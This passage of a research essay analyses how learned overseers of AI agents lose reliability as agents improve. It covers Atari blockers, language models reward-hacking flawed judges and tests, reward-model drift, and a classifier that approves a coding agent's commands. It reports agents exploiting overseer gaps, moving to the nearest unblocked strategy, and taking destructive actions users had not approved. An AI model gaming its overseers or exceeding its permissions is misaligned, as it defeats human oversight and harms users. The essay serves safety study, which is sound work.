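Wrong labels can also reverse the usual relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned from satellite images that contained shortcuts and some wrong labels. Among networks trained until they fitted the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The usual relation returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early. This may help explain why the label corrections made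 such a difference in Road Runner, since wrong labels may have done more harm in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

Most of this research measures accuracy, which, like total error, is a poor indicator of a blocker's miss rate. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) raises the same concern about data with a rare class, and adds a comparison using a score that weights each class equally.

### Larger pretrained models

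The Atari blockers were tiny networks trained from scratch. A developer today would probably start from a large model pretrained on a broad collection of images, text or robot recordings. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In some tasks the pretrained models fell on the same line as the others, so the gap between the two accuracies was no smaller than their accuracy on familiar data predicted. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pretrained models followed a different line, perhaps because their pretraining data included more camera angles.

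Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models pretrained on images paired with text. On the examples they had selected, the correlation was positive in all five image datasets they report, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the pretraining data may have included these public datasets, or the "familiar" and "unfamiliar" images may have been equally new to the models.

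Recent results on newer models still show large gaps.

- *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a classifier that reads the internal activations of a large robot model and predicts how the robot will fail. On a real robot, it beat the strategy of always naming the most common failure by 171% on tasks from its training data but by only 8% on new tasks. In simulation, the best improvements were 149% and 79%.
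- *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested similar classifiers that detect malicious requests to language models. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar data and fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data, across all model sizes.
- *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) measured a language model's own accuracy before and after changes to its prompts. In ten tests it fell by between 1 and 27 points. Typing errors, for example, reduced it from 96% to 80% on one task.

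The robot classifier is the most similar of these to a blocker, and its small gain on new tasks suggests that a large pretrained model does not solve the problem by itself. In the feature-strength project, safety-related features also remained mostly weak even in a model with 27 billion parameters, although harmfulness became more competitive.

A developer can tell a fine-tuned language model which rule to learn, which is an advantage over the Atari blockers. When the project named the intended feature in the prompt, fine-tuned models moved toward that feature in a large majority of cases. In the largest model this worked even for lying. Naming the feature had almost no effect on simple classifiers that read the model's activations. HIRL's blockers received only pictures, actions and labels, so the researchers could not tell them that the coyote is dangerous everywhere on the screen.

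## Why the miss rate can rise as the agent learns

A blocker that never changes can still miss a growing share of catastrophic actions, because that share depends on which catastrophic actions the agent attempts. Suppose that some attempts are familiar, meaning that they resemble the blocker's training data, and the rest are unfamiliar. Let m_F and m_U be the blocker's miss rates on familiar and unfamiliar attempts, and let x be the unfamiliar share of all attempts. The overall miss rate is

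m = m_F + x × (m_U − m_F).

After handover, m_F and m_U stay roughly fixed while x changes. If the blocker is worse at judging unfamiliar attempts, anything that raises x also raises the miss rate. The agent's training can raise x in three ways.

- **Drift:** the agent reaches new states as its play changes, and attempts catastrophes there that it could not attempt before.
- **Selection:** the agent stops attempting the actions that the blocker stops, so the attempts that remain are mostly ones that the blocker misses.
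- **Reinforcement:** some missed catastrophes earn reward, so the agent repeats them.

Drift and reinforcement add catastrophes. Selection removes them, even though it makes the miss rate worse.

### One blocker at three stages of training

In this invented example, the blocker always misses 1% of familiar attempts and 90% of unfamiliar ones. All counts are per million frames.

| | At first | After the agent learns from penalties | If unfamiliar catastrophes earn reward |
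|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attempts | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar attempts | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Familiar misses | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar misses | 9 | 9 | 900 |
| Total misses | 109 | about 9 | about 900 |
| Miss rate | 1.1% | about 45% | about 89% |

From the first column to the second, the miss rate rises about fortyfold while the number of catastrophes falls to a twelfth. In the last column, there are about eight times as many catastrophes as in the first. The number would exceed the first column's once there were more than about 120 unfamiliar attempts per million frames. The blocker and its threshold are the same in all three columns.

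The fall in familiar attempts is similar to the one in Pong, from roughly 6,000 per million frames to 10.

With drift alone, familiar attempts might stay at 10,000 while unfamiliar ones rose from 10 to 100 because the agent had reached a new area. There would then be 190 misses and a miss rate of 1.9%. Harm would grow by three quarters, but the miss rate would rise by less than one percentage point because familiar attempts would still make up 99% of the total.

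### Why the missed attempts remain

In the first column, the agent receives about 9,900 penalties for familiar attempts and one for an unfamiliar attempt. It therefore has plenty of evidence that familiar attempts are penalized, but almost none that unfamiliar ones are.

The example assumes that penalties for familiar catastrophes don't make the agent less likely to attempt unfamiliar ones. This is too pessimistic if the agent's network recognises a similarity that the blocker's network doesn't. If both kinds of attempt became 1,000 times rarer, the miss rate would stay at 1.1%. How much selection raises the miss rate therefore depends on how widely the agent generalises compared with the blocker.

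Selection doesn't require penalties from the overseer. A more skilled agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested this by having fixed language models, called verifiers, judge answers from 15 other models. The verifiers rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers when the answering model was stronger, and the trend persisted when the researchers reworded the verifiers' instructions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17%, which for a blocker means the miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. This comparison involves different models rather than one model during training, so reinforcement cannot explain it.

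### When a missed catastrophe is worth repeating

Whether reinforcement takes hold depends on what an attempt earns on average. Let c be the penalty for a blocked attempt and g the reward that follows a missed one, both measured against what the agent would have earned by acting safely. If the blocker misses a share m of such attempts, the average gain from one is

m × g − (1 − m) × c.

This is positive when g is greater than c × (1 − m)/m. For the familiar catastrophes in the example, the agent would have to gain more than 99 times the penalty from a miss. For the unfamiliar ones, it would have to gain more than a ninth of the penalty. If the blocker misses every attempt of some kind, the agent never receives the penalty for those attempts, so increasing the penalty has no effect on them.

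For Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty for their comparison agent 15,000 points above the best score that agents reached without oversight. If the agent with the failed blocker faced the same penalty, c was greater than g, and by the formula dying could benefit the agent only where the blocker missed more than half of the attempts. The blocker was therefore probably missing most of the fatal moves in the corner, although the paper doesn't report its miss rate there.

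Training can also reduce an overseer's false alarms. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a verifier designed to make consistent mistakes. The verifier's rules did not change during either of two experiments. In one, it accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers. In the other, it rejected every correct answer written in English. It rejected almost all correct answers at first, but this share fell quickly as the models learned to avoid English.

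An agent under a blocker receives a penalty when the blocker stops a safe action, so it learns to avoid those actions. It may also receive a reward when the blocker misses a catastrophic action. False positives can therefore become rarer while misses become more common. Since false positives usually make up most of the total error, the blocker could appear to be improving.

An agent has less incentive to exploit a blocker's errors than those of a classifier whose output is the reward. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering (2019)*, robots earn reward when a classifier judges that they have succeeded, so they can learn to reach states that are unlike the classifier's training data and that it wrongly accepts as successes. The paper concludes that ruling this out would require examples of failure from the entire state space. A blocker's miss earns the agent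 reward only if the environment rewards the catastrophe.

### How long discovery takes

An agent can't repeat a profitable catastrophe until it has stumbled on one. If this happens with probability p at each frame, independently of the others, the chance that it has happened by frame t is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

If the chance of a discovery is p on each frame, the average wait for one is 1/p frames. Suppose p was one in 16 million for the corner in Road Runner. The chance of a discovery during the 20,000 frames that trained the blocker would have been about 0.1%, but by frame 16 million it would have been 63%. Early training without a discovery is therefore weak evidence that a long run will be safe. It is also hard to estimate p from one discovery. If the first came at frame 16 million, the 95% confidence interval for p would run from about one in 630 million to one in 4 million.

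The probability p is the product of how often the agent attempts that kind of catastrophe and how often the blocker misses it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a similar product on a small language model that earned reward whenever an automated judge accepted its answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers knew of 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. The model almost never produced these by itself, so the researchers added varying numbers of examples to its earlier training. The model went on to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of worthless answer it exploited first had the highest product, but that kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

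These runs also show that an agent needs more than one success to learn to exploit a flaw. The agent had received between 234 and 804 rewards from a flaw before the researchers counted it as exploited, and doubling the product roughly halved the time this took. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for a blocker. If an agent needed 500 rewarded misses and began with nine per million frames, it would need about 56 million frames at that rate. In practice it would need fewer, because each reward makes the next miss more likely.

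Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the discovery of an exploit separately from the growth of its use. In each of eight training runs, they gave the judge one artificial preference, such as favoring self-praise. The model began to exploit the preference in six runs, between steps 68 and 478, and never did so in the other two. It tended to start earlier when the preferred feature had often accompanied good answers. Exploitation then grew quickly in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the judge preferred a strict format that the model had trouble producing.

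These results don't let us predict when a failure will occur from the agent's behaviour at handover. *SimHack (2026)* found that the same initial model can begin exploiting a flaw at very different times under different training settings, and that a model that rarely exploits a flaw at first may discover it and then exploit it rapidly. This is compatible with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who compared different flaws under the same training settings.

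A blocker usually has more than one gap. If the gaps have small probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of finding at least one depends on their sum, so closing a single gap may bring only a short delay. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the first flaw that a model had exploited, the model began exploiting another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports similar behaviour in models rewarded for passing flawed software tests. When the researchers closed some of the flaws, the models moved to others that still earned reward. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy".

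### Random search and the optimiser's curse

Saunders and colleagues describe the Road Runner agent as "performing a random search for adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, and researchers usually find one by deliberate calculation. The Road Runner agent searched at random until its first success. The penalty is the same whether the blocker's output is just above the threshold or close to 1, so the agent gets no signal that it is near a gap.

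A language model may depend less on chance to find exploits. Beigi and colleagues found that before models began exploiting the tests regularly, they became better at predicting which programs the tests would accept.

The search resembles a statistical effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) described in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will usually be worth less than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it would be about 2.

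A blocker's score is also an estimate, and the agent's training favours catastrophes whose danger the blocker underestimates. Suppose the scores of different kinds of catastrophic action are normally distributed, with a mean four standard deviations above the threshold. The blocker then misses about one kind in 32,000. If the errors are independent, a test on 100 kinds has a 0.3% chance of including one that the blocker misses, but an agent that eventually tries 100,000 kinds has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

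The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ greatly in value, because errors then seldom change which option ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their simulation results. Similarly, a blocker that separates safe from catastrophic actions by a wide margin leaves fewer errors for a search to find.

The comparison has limits. In the original setting, the person who chooses is disappointed. Here the agent collects the reward, and the developer, who expected a miss rate of 1%, is disappointed. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that the choice itself may be good and that the mistake is to take the estimate at face value. The developer makes that mistake by applying the held-out miss rate to attempts that the agent's training has selected. The harm can also be much greater than that of one disappointing choice,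 because the agent can use the same blocker error repeatedly.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate according to how uncertain it is. A blocker using this remedy would give less weight to a low danger score in a state where it has little training data.

The agent's own learning can suffer from the curse too. In algorithms that estimate the value of each action, Murphy explains, noise can make a bad action look best. In his example, an agent can end the episode at once with a reward of 0 or enter a state with many possible actions, each worth −0.1 on average. It may choose the second because a few lucky results make one of those actions look valuable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning (2015)* gives the size of the effect for one simple case. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, each learning target can be too high by up to

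γε × (n − 1)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of actions and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, this is 0.89ε. Such overestimates could cause drift by drawing an agent towards actions that it has rarely tried. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, which reduces this bias.

### Does a stronger agent make the blocker worse?

In Pong, the blocker missed no catastrophic actions, even after the agent mastered the game. It had in effect learned the true rule for which actions were catastrophic, so the mix of familiar and unfamiliar attempts did not affect its miss rate. Even the agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden strip could not learn from misses, because there were none.

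For the miss rate to stay flat, the blocker only has to be equally reliable on both kinds of attempt. If it blocks unfamiliar actions by default, m_U may even be lower than m_F, in which case the miss rate falls as the agent moves into new states.

Reinforcement also requires a reward for the catastrophe. In Road Runner, only the deaths that earned a reward persisted. Pong gives no reward for entering the strip. In Space Invaders, an agent could in principle gain by shooting a slit through its own barriers and attacking from behind it, but Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that theirs did so. The success in Space Invaders is therefore some evidence that a blocker can withstand drift and selection, but little evidence that it can withstand reinforcement.

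Overseers of language models show the same contrast. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an overseer's error depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one study they review, programming tests accepted some faulty programs, but the problem did not grow over 800 training steps. They also warn that there is little evidence that an overseer's errors generally shift as a policy improves, and they treat this as a hypothesis for verifiers that check answers against a known solution.

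Greater skill can also lead an agent away from danger. A driver who learns to keep more distance from other cars will have fewer close calls of every kind, including kinds the blocker would have missed. If unfamiliar attempts fall at least as fast as familiar ones, the miss rate doesn't rise. But skill can also lead an agent toward danger, as it did for the simulated robot that could reach the obstacle only after learning to walk.

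The overseer can also do worse without the agent becoming stronger. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a model got better at earning a verifier's approval by learning to trigger a mistake in the verifier. The method it used ruined its arithmetic, and its share of correct answers fell almost to zero.

A stronger agent may even have less to gain from a miss. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, models exploited the judges only on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom earned a reward. Similarly, a Road Runner agent that was already good at Level 2 would have had less reason to die on Level 1.

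## Evidence from other learned overseers

Researchers have rarely tested a blocker on an agent that keeps improving, so most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as safety filters in new environments, reward models for chatbots, predictors of failure, and a classifier that approves a coding agent's commands. The cause of the shift matters in each case. A fixed policy in a changed environment cannot respond to the overseer's mistakes, but a policy that keeps learning can give up the actions that the overseer catches and repeat the ones it misses. An overseer that works well in new environments could therefore still fail as an agent improves.

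### Safety filters in changed environments

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* tested a blocker on 5-by-5 grid worlds, each with one goal and one lava square. The agent trained on a limited number of layouts and then had one attempt at each new layout. Lava was just as deadly in the new layouts and every move had the same effect, so this was covariate shift caused by the environment.

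The blocker's labels came from the game rather than a human. The agent could walk into the lava during training, and the researchers recorded every state-action pair and whether it ended in catastrophe. The dataset therefore covered all million episodes of the agent's training, including the deaths that a human overseer would have prevented. At test time, the blocker checked the agent's actions in order of preference until it accepted one. If it rejected all of them, the episode ended.

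Without a blocker, the agent still walked into lava in some new layouts after training on 1,000 others. The blocker reduced these deaths, but with more than 100 training layouts, the agent also reached the goal less often with the blocker. The researchers suspect false positives caused this. A blocker that ends episodes early can reduce catastrophes without being good at recognising them. The results cover only deaths and goals reached, so they don't show how much of the drop in deaths came from ending episodes early.

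Averaging nine separately trained agents also reduced deaths in the grid worlds, but similar methods did not help significantly in CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels where the catastrophe was falling into lava. The researchers trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels and combined their choices by majority vote or averaging. They did not test a blocker there. They suspect that CoinRun is harder because the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't avoid it once in the air, whereas in the grid worlds the fatal move leads straight into the lava.

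The disagreement between the five agents still helped to predict catastrophes. The researchers computed a warning score

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the mean of the agents' estimates of future reward, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and α and β are adjustable weights. They tested the score on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including σ gave better predictions of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less when the agents had trained on more levels or when the score had to predict further ahead. This limits its use for blocking, because one step before the catastrophe the agent is probably already in the air.

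Two papers from 2026 test more elaborate filters. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight algorithms designed for safety to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on a single patient and then tested it on others. For seven of the algorithms, blood glucose stayed in the target range 83% to 89% of the time for the training patients but only 74% to 78% for new ones. The eighth algorithm did badly on both.

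The researchers then added a shield, which forecasts a patient's glucose after each candidate action and makes the policy less likely to choose actions with a dangerous forecast. They tested it with all eight algorithms on three groups of patients, and time in the target range rose in 22 of the 24 combinations, by up to 14 percentage points. But among patients with type 2 diabetes and no insulin pump, the shield made glucose levels more variable for three algorithms. It also helped the weakest policy very little, because it can only choose among the actions that the policy already considers likely.

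The shift in this experiment was only partly covariate shift, because the same dose affects patients differently and the policy can't observe the traits responsible. The shield uses records from each new patient to adjust its forecasts for these differences. HIRL's blocker receives no such data after handover.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee that depends on the forecasts staying accurate. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates a patient's glucose by more than ε. If the shield rejects every action with a forecast below the danger limit plus ε, then any action it permits keeps the true level above the limit with probability at least 1 − α. The danger limit was 70 mg/dL and the shield's threshold was 80, so ε was 10. The accuracy assumption could fail for a patient unlike those in the training data.

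Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a filter for a simulated four-legged robot. A group of networks estimates the probability that the robot will get through the next H steps without failing, and the filter adjusts the robot's action when that estimate drops. The researchers trained the filter on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with sudden pushes or random noise in the robot's actions. The robot succeeded more often with this filter than with no filter or an existing type of learned filter. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps the filter tended to become overcautious under the new conditions, much like the blocker in the grid worlds.

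The noise in the robot's actions was meant to simulate a worse policy, whereas a blocker faces a better one. The training method does account for improvement. Failures become rarer as the robot learns, so Ju and colleagues store old failures separately and include a fixed share of them in every training batch. They argue that the filter would otherwise forget these failures and miss more of them. But their ablation varies only how far ahead the filter looks, so it doesn't show how much the stored failures help. The filter also trains alongside the policy, so it is never applied to a much later policy after training only on early data.

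In all three studies, the policy stayed fixed during the test. The results are therefore evidence about how a filter handles unfamiliar inputs, but not about an agent that keeps learning and can adapt to the filter's mistakes.

### Reward models as the policy changes

A reward model's situation is closer to a blocker's in this respect. It learns from the early answers of a language model policy and then has to score later ones, which shift because the policy is training to earn higher scores.

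Ackermann and colleagues show the loss of accuracy most directly in a toy problem, where an action is a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. They measured how often the reward model and the true reward agreed on which of two actions from the current policy was better. Agreement started high but fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose and then declined, even though the policy was still training to increase its score from the reward model.

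Ackermann and colleagues ran their main experiments on language models that write summaries. A large existing reward model stood in for the human, choosing between pairs of summaries and judging the final results. A smaller reward model learned from about 278,000 of these choices. In the standard method, this smaller model stays fixed while the language model trains. The team instead paused the language model's training twice to retrain the smaller model on the same pairs, weighted by how likely the current policy was to produce them.

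With Pythia 1B, a small language model, the standard method produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. The new method raised this to 73.6%. The improvement was larger for one bigger model, from 47.3% to 75.4% in a single run. It was smaller on a chatbot task, at about 3 percentage points.

The weights probably don't explain most of this improvement. True density ratios vary so much between answers that a few pairs would dominate the training, so the researchers capped the ratios at 10 and then flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. No pair could then have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that had become a trillion times less likely still had a weight of about 0.97. The retrained reward model therefore learned from almost the same weighted data as the original. Less extreme flattening, with powers of up to 0.03, did not give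 consistently better results.

Another change accounts for much of the gain. The standard method penalises the language model's KL divergence from its starting point. The new method penalises divergence from the policy at the latest retraining instead, which allows the model to move further overall. Ackermann and colleagues tested the changes separately, with one run each.

| Training method | Win rate |
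|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with parts of the training algorithm reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the new reference point for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

The new reference point alone gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining gain may come from the weights or from replacing the reward model, since a policy that has adapted to one model's errors may be unable to exploit those of a newly trained one. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would help separate these explanations, but the comparison above does not include that test.

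Ackermann and colleagues measured the quality of the summaries, not how the reward model's accuracy changed during training. Other recent work comes closer to measuring that change.

- *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared reward models trained on answers from three language models, one of which was the policy itself. All three reward models improved on held-out answers like those in their own training data. But the two trained on other models' answers did not improve the policy's results on later tasks, possibly because they generalised poorly to its answers. This is the same weakness that HIRL's held-out test has.
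- *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed language models through five passes over the training data. A mechanism called a drift controller changed the reward when training began to concentrate on one part of it. Without this controller, win rates fell by 9.35 percentage points between the second and fifth passes when the reward model had 2 billion parameters, and by 8.10 points when it had 8 billion. The controller made almost no difference during the first pass, so a short test would not have revealed the problem.
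- *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such decline. It trained a language model for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout. The reward's probabilities were also closer to the truth than those of a comparison judge, with an average calibration error of 0.074 against 0.141.

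The last result is good evidence that a learned judge can stay accurate on average while a policy changes. However, 100 steps may be too few for a problem to appear, since one model in the experiments by Wang and colleagues began exploiting its judge only at step 478. A rare error also has little effect on an average. If the judge gave full reward to a type of wrong answer that made up 1% of all answers, the average reward would rise by only 0.01.

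Even very simple errors can matter. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologies may have accompanied good answers in the training data, but a policy can add one to any answer. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) cite the policy's drift as a reason to keep updating the reward model during training.

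Evidence from reward models probably overstates the danger for a blocker, since a blocker's misses don't always earn the agent reward. It is most relevant to games like Road Runner, where misses did earn reward.

### A predictor that learned from weaker agents

The best evidence that early data can remain useful comes from a method for testing agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for situations where a well-trained agent fails. Random testing is slow because these failures are rare. One of their agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall.

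The researchers therefore trained a network on records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. The network took in the starting situation and information about the version of the agent, such as how long it had trained, and predicted the probability of failure. To test the final agent, they generated many starting situations at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They did the same for a simulated car, where the starting situation was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall.

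The table gives the number of episodes needed for two tasks. The first two rows are medians over five agents. The other two rows give the episodes it took to estimate an agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
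| Estimating the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

At the median, the predictor found failures with 198 times fewer episodes in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. What it learned from weak agents still applied to strong ones, and the shift here came entirely from the policy.

This works only if agents fail in related ways as they improve. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a simple formula. Let x be the starting situation and θ the version of the agent, and suppose the probability of failure is

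f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ).

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the situation and h(θ) the overall weakness of the agent. Training lowers h but leaves g unchanged, so a sharp bend that is ten times as dangerous as a gentle one for a beginner is also ten times as dangerous as a gentle one for an expert. If the early agents fail 1,000 times as often as the final one, they provide 1,000 times as many examples to learn g from. The predictor may estimate h badly for the final agent, which hardly ever fails, but that error multiplies every score by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking of the situations.

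A search for failures needs only this ranking, but a blocker compares each score with a fixed threshold, so it also needs the scores to be about right. Suppose the final agent has a 0.05% chance of failing in some situation, but a predictor trained on weak agents estimates 50%. The search would still choose the right situation to test, but a blocker with a 10% threshold would stop the agent there unnecessarily. Uesato and colleagues note that predictors trained on weaker agents do tend to overestimate risk, which is at least a safer error for a blocker than underestimating it.

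Missing a new kind of failure is more serious. Suppose that 90% of the final agent's failures happen in situations that the predictor ranks as very risky, while the other 10% are a new kind that it ranks as safe. The search would still find a failure within a few attempts, and it only needs one. A blocker has to catch every failure, so if it relied on the same scores, it would miss a tenth of the catastrophes, and perhaps a growing share if the agent learned to avoid the familiar ones.

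The results for estimating the failure rate are closer to what a blocker needs, because a good estimate requires testing all the common kinds of failure. The predictor's advantage was much smaller for this task, at 14 times for driving and 34 times for the humanoid. Even so, estimating the rate is a weaker requirement than missing no failures, since an estimate within a factor of three could leave out more than half of them. The researchers report similar results with other margins.

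The general pattern that the predictor learned from early failures stayed useful after the individual examples had gone out of date. For comparison, the researchers restarted the humanoid from the exact positions that had made it fall during training, beginning with the most recent. For the median agent, this took about 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor's 33. One of the five agents no longer fell from any of its old positions, though it could still fall from others.

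This experiment was also easier than a blocker's task in three ways. First, the predictor judged starting situations, which in the humanoid task came from the same distribution throughout. The agent's improvement changed how often each situation led to failure but didn't give the predictor new kinds of input, which is close to the opposite of covariate shift. Second, the predictor could learn from versions of the agent throughout its training, while HIRL's blocker learns from the first few hours. Third, the agent couldn't learn from the predictor's mistakes, because the researchers used the predictor only after the agent's training had finished.

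The study therefore supports using early failures to decide where to look for later ones, but it does not show that a blocker trained on the early ones would catch every later failure.

### A classifier that approves a coding agent's commands

Outside research, developers now use overseers that resemble HIRL's blocker. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer and originally asked the user to approve each risky one. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes this decision instead. Like a blocker, the classifier checks proposed actions before they take effect, although some low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the check.

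The classifier is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model with written instructions that include more than twenty rules about what to block. It did not learn by imitating human decisions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The model first does a quick check of every action it receives, with instructions to block when in doubt. If this check flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length before deciding.

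Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

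The second stage makes the classifier much less disruptive, but it also more than doubles the miss rate on real overeager actions. If dangerous actions are rare, the total error still falls from about 8.5% to about 0.4%.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the quick check, so the check's miss rate may be higher than 6.6% on new incidents.

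In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user, for example, had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which did not give it permission to overwrite the history. This is a different problem from the one in Road Runner, where the blocker may have failed to recognise danger in an unfamiliar part of the screen.

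Even so, the miss rate could change with the agent. In an invented example, the classifier misses 5% of dangerous actions when the user clearly hasn't agreed and 40% when consent is ambiguous. If a third of dangerous actions involve ambiguous consent, the overall miss rate is about 17%. If a better agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so that two thirds of the remaining dangerous actions involve ambiguous consent, the miss rate rises to about 28%.

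Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which the company hired 1,053 people to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

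This suggests that written rules have an advantage over imitation. If a developer had trained a blocker on these testers' decisions, 86% of the dangerous commands in its training data would have been labeled "allowed". HIRL's overseers were researchers watching for one specific catastrophe, so their labels were probably much better. But for a broad task with many approval requests, human decisions may be too unreliable to copy.

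The planted commands provide no evidence about policy-driven shift, because the agent did not choose them. The change in miss rate from 17% to 11% does not show improvement over time either, because the two rates were measured on different commands and Anthropic had been strengthening the classifier over the preceding months.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. These figures are closer to a catastrophe rate than to a miss rate, because they don't account for how many dangerous actions the agents attempted.

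Neither of Anthropic's posts gives separate miss rates for successive versions of the agent. Measuring them would require keeping the classifier fixed, giving several versions of the agent the same tasks, and having people label the dangerous actions, including those the classifier allowed.

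## Detecting unfamiliar states and calling the human back

A blocker that fails only in unfamiliar states would be safe if a human took over whenever the agent reached one. Saunders and colleagues propose this but did not test it. The blocker would work alone in regions the agent had already visited, and the human would take a break until the agent came close to a new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the human would come back when the agent was about to enter a new room.

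For any new kind of catastrophe, they require the program that decides when to call the human to either block the action itself or make sure that the human is watching. The program may raise false alarms, which only take up the human's time, but it must never miss a novel catastrophe. At 0.8 seconds per frame, though, checking false alarms on 1% of 100 million frames would take about 220 hours.

A catastrophe gets through only if the detector raises no alarm and the blocker allows the action. If each fails on 10% of novel catastrophes, 1% get through when the failures are independent, and 10% when both fail on the same ones. Shared failures are a real risk when both rely on the same network, because a state that the network represents as an ordinary safe one will score low for both danger and novelty.

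Saunders and colleagues also mention a version in which nobody has to be on call. The detector blocks any action that might lead to a new state, and a human reviews the blocked actions later. This suits a program that can wait, but not a car on a motorway, where stopping to wait for a reviewer is dangerous.

### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

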